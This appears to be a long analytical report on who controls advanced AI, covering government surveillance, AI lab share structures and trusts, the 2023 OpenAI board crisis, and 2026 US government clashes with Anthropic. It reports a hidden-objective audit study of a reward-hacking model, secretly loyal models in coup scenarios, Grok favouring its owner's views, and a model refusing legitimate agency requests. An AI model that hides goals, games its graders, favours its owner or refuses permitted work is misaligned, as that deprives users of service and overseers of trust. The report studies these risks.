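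The American company Clearview AI built a database of faces from pictures on social media and offered police forces access to it. It left Canada after the country's privacy commissioner began to investigate police use of the product. In Austria, police used facial recognition to identify a person from a climate protest in Vienna in 2023 and prosecuted them, but the authorities later dropped the case because the police had overstepped their powers at the protest.

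Some legislatures have restricted facial recognition before it was deployed. Portland, Oregon, banned it, although a city ordinance cannot bind a federal agency such as ICE. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. It is less strict about searching recordings afterwards, which is how the Austrian police seem to have found their suspect.

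A legislature can also remove limits on surveillance. In 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride events and allowed the police to identify participants with facial recognition, which Privacy International considers a direct breach of the AI Act. Tens of thousands of people still marched through Budapest that June, despite the threat of identification. Hungary was one of the countries Feldstein left out of his 2019 index because he had heard of AI surveillance there but could not verify it.

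These limits are evidence against lock-in in the countries concerned, because people outside the government could still make it change course. But the limits are uneven, since a police force that loses a case can often continue the surveillance under new rules, while a protester who loses one may go to prison. If courts could no longer decide such cases, or if governments ignored their rulings as Russia does, that would be a much worse sign than ten more countries buying cameras.

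### Adoption, effectiveness and secrecy

Governments may buy AI surveillance that hardly works, and Feldstein's 2022 update gives several examples. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed level over the next several years. A smart-city project in Kenya had barely started after 13 years of legal and practical problems. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as "security theater", meant to intimidate without making anyone safer.

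None of these examples is a proper test. Crime in Punjab might have risen faster without the cameras, and a system that fails to reduce theft could still frighten people away from a protest. But the examples are a good reason not to assume that AI has strengthened the government in all 97 countries with AI surveillance. Sheena Greitens, a political scientist whom Feldstein quotes, found almost no rigorous evidence on what Chinese surveillance platforms achieve outside China. Studies of exports since then have been better at measuring who buys these systems than what happens afterwards.

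Documented cases have the opposite problem, because people collect them for the harm they reveal. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance and chose its examples to show how governments abuse it. If police scanned the crowd at 500 protests and made wrongful arrests at five, a collection of abuses would include only those five. They would be enough to prove that abuse happens and show how it works, but estimating how common it is would require records of all 500 protests, which police forces seldom publish.

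Secrecy distorts the comparison between countries as well. A journalist in a democracy can often request a contract or attend a council meeting, while a journalist in a closed autocracy may have to wait for a leak. If a list contains no false reports, then

$$\text{documented share}=\text{true share}\times\text{chance of finding proof}$$

The 2019 index lists 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies as using AI surveillance. If, for example, Feldstein's researchers could find proof in 80% of the democracies that used it but in only 45% of the autocracies that did, the true shares would be 64% and 82%, and autocracies would be the heavier users. Nobody knows the real chances of finding proof, so the index cannot show which kind of government uses AI surveillance more.

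The spread of these systems is also weak evidence for lock-in scenarios over the "normal technology" account, since both predict more AI surveillance. Stronger evidence would be a system that let a ruler watch and punish people without the cooperation of police officers, judges or local officials. The closest cases above are those in which one agency can search records that used to belong to many agencies.

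## Company documents and boardroom events: who controls the labs

The head of a leading AI developer can influence what its models refuse to do, who may use them and what the next generation learns. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose who could replace that person. At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a five-seat trust picks most of the board. Much less is public about who inside the leading companies can change how a model is trained.

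### Legal control and operational control

Legal control of a company is the power to win shareholder votes, choose directors and amend the charter. Operational control of its AI is the ability to instruct the models, change their training and read their activity logs. A person may have some of one kind of control without the other, such as an engineer who has the right password but owns no shares, or a trustee who helps choose the board but has never seen the training code.

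In most companies, shareholders elect the board, and the board, as Anthropic explains in its account of its trust, selects and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive who misuses a model, but only after it finds out. If an executive secretly builds AI systems loyal to them, the board could find out too late.

### More votes than shares

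Dual-class shares let founders sell most of a company and keep most of the votes. The founders hold shares with several votes each, often ten, and the public buys shares with one vote. If the founders own a fraction $f$ of all shares and each of their shares has $k$ votes, their share of the vote is

$$\frac{kf}{kf+(1-f)}$$

With ten votes per share, they keep a majority until they own less than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9%.

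Meta and Alphabet both have some shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than half of its votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Other investors have repeatedly proposed giving every Meta share one vote, and Zuckerberg has had enough votes to defeat these proposals. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes, although neither is chief executive. Google DeepMind spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

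SpaceX gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, extra votes before it listed its shares in June 2026. The boards of SpaceX and Meta could in principle dismiss their chief executives, but a chief executive with most of the votes can replace the directors.

Arrangements like these are common outside AI. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders of AI companies would probably want such shares even without political ambitions, so the shares are very weak evidence for lock-in scenarios. They would matter a great deal if a founder did try to misuse advanced AI, because other shareholders could not vote them out.

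### Public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Anthropic and the commercial part of OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

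This duty gives directors more freedom to turn down profits, but it hardly forces them to. The law accepts almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably choose. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public harmed by a model would need another legal claim. A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. xAI was one under Nevada law until 2024, when it gave up the status without announcing it, as CNBC reported the following year.

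A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. People have long used such trusts to pay for the upkeep of graves, for example. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a dead person's children, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Humanity can't sue a negligent trustee, so the documents of a purpose trust meant to benefit humanity have to give someone else the right to enforce its purpose.

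Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that has no monetary value but lets the trust elect directors. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who designed the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that its power would grow until it could elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to accept a decision that costs the company money.

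### Anthropic's two majorities

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Three of them matter most for control:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F, a single share | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

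The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the other three directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's majority of the board, because the two powers apply to different decisions. Employees have Class E shares, which carry votes on a few limited matters. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which carry no vote unless the law requires one.

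Unlike Zuckerberg's shares, the founders' share gives them voting power that doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and all seven together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and at least 50.1% of the general vote.

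Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that vote. The number needed falls as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could outvote every other shareholder. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees, as could happen if one left and the other six split evenly, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, which lets the other shareholders decide.

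The trust's share has no expiry date, but its trustees can change. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls relying on five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

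In October, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who hope for a senior job at Anthropic have a reason not to antagonise its managers, even if they own no shares, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he went easy on the company as a trustee.

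Others can also override the trust. Before Anthropic went public, a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust's power, according to Fortune (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust under the new structure if the employees support them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

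Anthropic's structure is hard for outsiders to change, but it falls well short of lock-in. The founders' power ends if enough of them leave, and the founders and employees could rewrite the trust's powers.

Partners without votes can still influence Anthropic through money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts that Anthropic published with its filing. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, which rewards Anthropic for selling more AI. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure they create. The contracts also let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares of two charities.

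### Who could stop a release?

If Anthropic's managers want to release a model that some directors think is too dangerous, the directors may not get to vote on it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the filing that sends such decisions to the board. The trustees cannot order a delay themselves because they have no authority over daily management.

The trust chooses four of the board's seven members, enough to block the release if the board did vote and to dismiss Amodei if he ignored the decision. But loops reports that one of those four seats was empty in early October, and that under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three directors chosen by the trust had opposed a release that month and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have approved it. The trust could have prevented this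 by filling the seat before the vote.

The trust could also replace its own directors if they voted for the release, but it would have to learn about the plan in time. loops notes that the charter requires Anthropic to tell the trust before some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but releasing a model to customers is not the same as transferring it.

The founders could not settle the matter with their 50.1% either, because it does not let them remove the trust's directors. They would have to win over the employees and change the trust's powers, and the release would probably happen before they finished. If the founders disagreed, the three who wanted a delay might have no formal way to get one. Class A investors could sell their shares or complain.

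The trust's directors could also replace a chief executive who wanted to hold back a model that they wanted to release. The trust can therefore push Anthropic towards caution or away from it, depending on whom it appoints. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one holder, the trust, can elect most of the board. This status exempts Anthropic from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

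### OpenAI after 2025

OpenAI began as a charity and later added a business to raise money. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business, but it can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI put this in an agreement with California's attorney general, who had the power to challenge the restructuring.

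Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, who thinks the final agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals OpenAI considered, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. State officials with no shares in OpenAI helped decide who would control it. But the agreement may not last. Someone Fortune interviewed wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

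OpenAI has clearer public rules than Anthropic about who can stop a release. An internal group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. There is no public record of the committee doing so against Altman's wishes.

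The committee's independence depends on its members. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Aprill thinks it is hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, is a foundation director and a non-voting observer on the business's board.

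The five companies differ in who has the last word and in what could take it away:

| Company | Who can replace most of the board | What could end this power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust | A vote to change the trust, if enough founders and employees agree |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | A change to its charter and its agreement with the state |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | Musk giving up enough of his votes |
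| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg selling enough of his shares |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Their selling enough shares, or falling out |

Under ordinary conditions, one person makes the final decisions at two of the five companies, while at least two people have to agree at the other three. Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios do not require a single controlling shareholder, but one person can keep a plan secret more easily than five trustees or a whole board can.

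### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had full legal authority over Altman in November 2023. It dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The board lost because employees and investors could withhold what the company needed to operate. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have endangered that sale. Investors could not vote the directors out, but they could withhold money, and Microsoft supplied the computing power. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept legal control of the company but lost almost all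 its staff.

An independent review later concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted to remove Altman, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying, relying heavily on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly about the removal either way. He also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI.

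Sutskever's testimony is a participant's account, given in a bitter lawsuit, and Altman's supporters dispute the memo's accusations. But the testimony fits the simplest explanation of the outcome, that the directors understood their legal powers and badly misjudged the staff. They also gave the staff few reasons to support them, so a better-prepared board might have won.

Formal control of an AI company did matter in this episode, although some people take the episode as proof that such control is worthless. The board removed Altman, and he returned only after the company agreed to a new board and an investigation. The employees also had an unusually good alternative, because a rich company promised to hire all of them. Anthropic's trust would have an easier fight if the company's staff agreed with it.

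The episode is more useful for judging scenarios in which AI replaces employees. In 2023 the staff were a check on the board, and they used their leverage to help the chief executive. If AI systems had been doing most of OpenAI's research, a threat by 700 people to resign would have put much less pressure on the board. Whoever could give orders to the AI might then have won. Even with the legal right to fire the chief executive, a board would need a person or system that obeyed it to revoke his access to the company's computers.

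### Who can change the models?

Some of the best public evidence about operational control comes from xAI's mistakes. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. In July users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial topics. xAI said the model could identify its maker and searched for a view that matched the company's, and xAI changed the instructions.

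Users spotted both cases within days, so neither involved a secret loyalty. The first suggests that someone could change a widely used model without the approval xAI's own rules required. The second suggests that a model can come to favour its owner without an explicit order. xAI has since published Grok's system prompts, which makes crude changes easier to notice but would not help outsiders detect a preference trained into the model.

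Developers have also begun to publish rules about power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. It tells Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether people are gaining power by fair means such as elections, whether courts and the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped some past attempts to seize power. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec commits the company not to let its models facilitate mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes.

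Such rules address what makes a loyal AI workforce dangerous, and they let outsiders check a public model's behaviour against the company's promises. But the people the rules are meant to restrain also write them and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An executive who wanted help with a coup would presumably use a model that is not released to the public.

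Audits could detect a hidden loyalty if the auditors had enough access. Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to secretly pursue high scores from the programs that grade its answers during training, including by exploiting those programs' flaws. Four teams then tried to discover this aim. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed.

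The experiment is small, and a real plotter would try harder to hide the aim and might withhold the training data. It still suggests that an army that can only question a model it has bought would struggle to find a secret loyalty. None of the five companies appears to have published an outside audit with full access that looked specifically for loyalty to the company's own leaders. METR's assessment of Anthropic looked at the pace of AI research instead.

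Employees are more likely than auditors to see something suspicious. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after reporters exposed it. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for reports. The law protects only employees who assess or manage safety risks, and it defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths and property damage, so an engineer who noticed colleagues training a model to favour the chief executive might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

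The public knows almost nothing about the internal controls that matter most here. The companies generally do not disclose how many people must approve a change to a model's training, whether a chief executive can use a version without the usual safeguards, or who reads the logs of such use. Anthropic's filing describes how to replace a director in far more detail than any developer has described how it would stop its own chief executive from misusing a model.

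### Reading the documents and the episodes

A company's filing is reliable evidence about voting power because investors can sue over false statements in it. It is less reliable for predicting who would win a fight for control. OpenAI's documents in 2023 gave the board the power to dismiss Altman but did not mention that staff might leave with him. Anthropic's trust has never been publicly tested in a dispute with the company's founders, so nobody knows whether its four trustees would defy the founders, or whether employees would let them.

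Boardroom crises reveal how people use their power, but they are rare, and the public mostly learns about them when someone loses and has a reason to talk. If a chief executive quietly altered a model's training and met no resistance, there would be no lawsuit or testimony to reveal it.

Founders in many industries want to keep control of their companies, so another founder holding shares with extra votes would add little to the case for lock-in scenarios. It would be more worrying if an AI developer exempted its chief executive from the logging and access rules that applied to everyone else, because neither keeping control of a company nor selling AI requires that exemption.

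## Contracts, orders and court cases: how governments and developers deal with each other

A government can overrule an AI developer no matter who owns it. The US government overruled Anthropic twice in 2026. In March it excluded the company's models from military systems because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public for 19 days. Both episodes are evidence that a leading developer still has to answer to the state. They also gave a few officials more say over AI, mostly without published rules.

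### Customer, backer, regulator and coercer

Governments and companies often call their dealings "partnerships", a word that covers at least four relationships. A government can be a customer, offering money that the company can decline. It can be a backer, paying for part of a company or its equipment. It can be a regulator, applying the same rules to every company in the same position. It can also coerce one company, using threats to get something the company has refused to give.

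In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Buying from four developers makes the military less dependent on any one of them, which counts slightly against the scenario in which a single supplier plants a secret loyalty throughout an army. The sums are also small for these companies. Spread evenly over two years, Anthropic's maximum is $50 million every six months, or about 0.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

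States also pay for data centres. The British government funded Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Google owned roughly a thousand times as much computing power at the end of that year. Abu Dhabi's MGX was among the first investors in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. President Trump presented the plan at the White House in January 2025, but the US government promised none of the money. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are also planning a large site in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government backs the project, but the US government can stop it by refusing export licences for the chips.

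In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting subsidies it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake gives officials less control over Intel than they later tried to exert over Anthropic, in which the government owned no shares.

Regulation and coercion are harder to tell apart, because officials can use regulatory powers against a single company. It helps to ask whether they published the rule beforehand, gave reasons and left the company a realistic way to appeal.

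### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic gave them more freedom than ordinary customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

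In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. American agencies can, for instance, buy personal data from commercial brokers that they might need a warrant to collect themselves, and AI could combine such data into profiles of millions of people.

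Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of sensitive government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

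Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth's announcement was a much greater threat to Anthropic than the loss of its contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If they had followed the order literally, Anthropic might have been unable to run its models for anyone. The formal designations Hegseth signed on 3 March were narrower and concerned the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems and by its contractors.

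On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The talks were still going on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, when Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results:

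| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive, according to the majority |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August | Upheld the designation on 25 September, by 2–1 |

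In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

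The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in the press. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids. She also noted that other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

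The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the final opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

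Katsas and Rao also addressed the evidence that Anthropic cannot interfere with an installed model. They reasoned that the Pentagon will want newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. They did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law.

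Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deception and subversion, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions and enforced them. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That risk is the most worrying part of the ruling for anyone concerned about concentrated power. Every developer retrains its models, so the argument about new versions would also apply to OpenAI or Google if either later objected to a military use.

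On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the rehearing. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Congress could also settle the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defence bill that would bar the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

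### How good were the Pentagon's reasons?

The Pentagon had better reasons for caution than Michael's memo suggests. AI models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could get people killed. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

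Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

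The Pentagon's position also has a democratic argument behind it. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but the public did not elect Anthropic's directors or the seven founders who hold a majority in most shareholder votes. If developers could veto military operations, a few executives would gain power over the armed forces.

All of this supports changing suppliers, which Amodei had offered to help with, much more than it supports trying to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to defence. Anthropic told the court that if the measures took effect again, it would lose half or more of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in 2026. A government that can threaten losses of that size has far more influence than a customer with a $200 million contract.

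The two limits were also weaker than either side's public statements implied. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see whether the Pentagon was keeping to them, so it might have learned of a breach only through a leak. The Pentagon therefore had little reason to fear that enforcing the contract would stop a weapon mid-operation, and Americans had little assurance that the contract would prevent mass surveillance. The model might still have refused some requests because of its training, but the Pentagon can test for that before it installs a new version.

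### Permission to release a model

The second conflict concerned the public. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Officials were worried about hacking, a reasonable concern after Mythos had found so many software flaws. The order called the arrangement voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

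Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the Fable controls as a ban on use by foreigners. Americans lost access too, probably because online providers rarely know every user's nationality. The government let Anthropic restore access to the models on 1 July.

OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to a request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

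Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies got early access to the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that it asks for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American open-weight models are exempt, which leaves one way to publish a model without asking officials first. Industry executives said skipping the review would be risky for the affected companies.

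### Is this a licensing system?

In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The government withdrew one company's models, that company's main competitor then delayed a launch at the government's request, and the launch went ahead after officials approved it. No single step amounts to licensing, but other developers can infer from the sequence what might happen if they decline to cooperate.

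People with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had described the order in June as creating an involuntary approval system. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS.

A June article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the order created no licensing power and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to license models without a basis in law. That may be right about a formal licence, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and a short restriction can end before a judge rules on it. In the Pentagon dispute, the San Francisco court took about two and a half weeks to issue even a temporary order, almost as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable.

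The secrecy makes abuse possible, but it is not evidence that any has taken place. Conner suggests that before an election, an administration could class its own party's national committee as a "trusted partner" and leave out the other party's. It could also delay one developer's model but not that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Outsiders cannot check for either, because they don't know the criteria or who received access. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that a different administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way.

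Both restrictions ended within three weeks, so they look more like hurried security measures than attempts to keep advanced AI from the public. Competition also discourages long delays. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. The government's 30 days of early access would matter more if AI progress sped up.

### What the European Union can do

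The European Union has comparable powers, but it set them out in law in advance. Legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market.

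The Commission can also impose fines. If a company's worldwide annual turnover is $T$, the largest possible fine is

$$\max(0.03\,T,\ \text{€15 million})$$

The percentage gives the larger figure once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could owe up to €900 million, several times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract.

A developer can read these rules before it builds a model, and it can challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Europe's system is therefore closer to an accountable check on private power. The Commission also has no army or police force that could use a model it had kept from everyone else.

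The AI Act does not cover models that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not have protected Anthropic's two conditions if a European army had objected to them, and it does not limit the uses of AI that matter most in coup scenarios.

### A check on companies or more power for the state?

The export controls showed that the US government could take a leading model off the market within days, which is evidence that developers have not yet become too powerful to govern. The Pentagon dispute is weaker evidence of this, because Anthropic refused the government's terms, kept selling to other customers and listed its shares in November.

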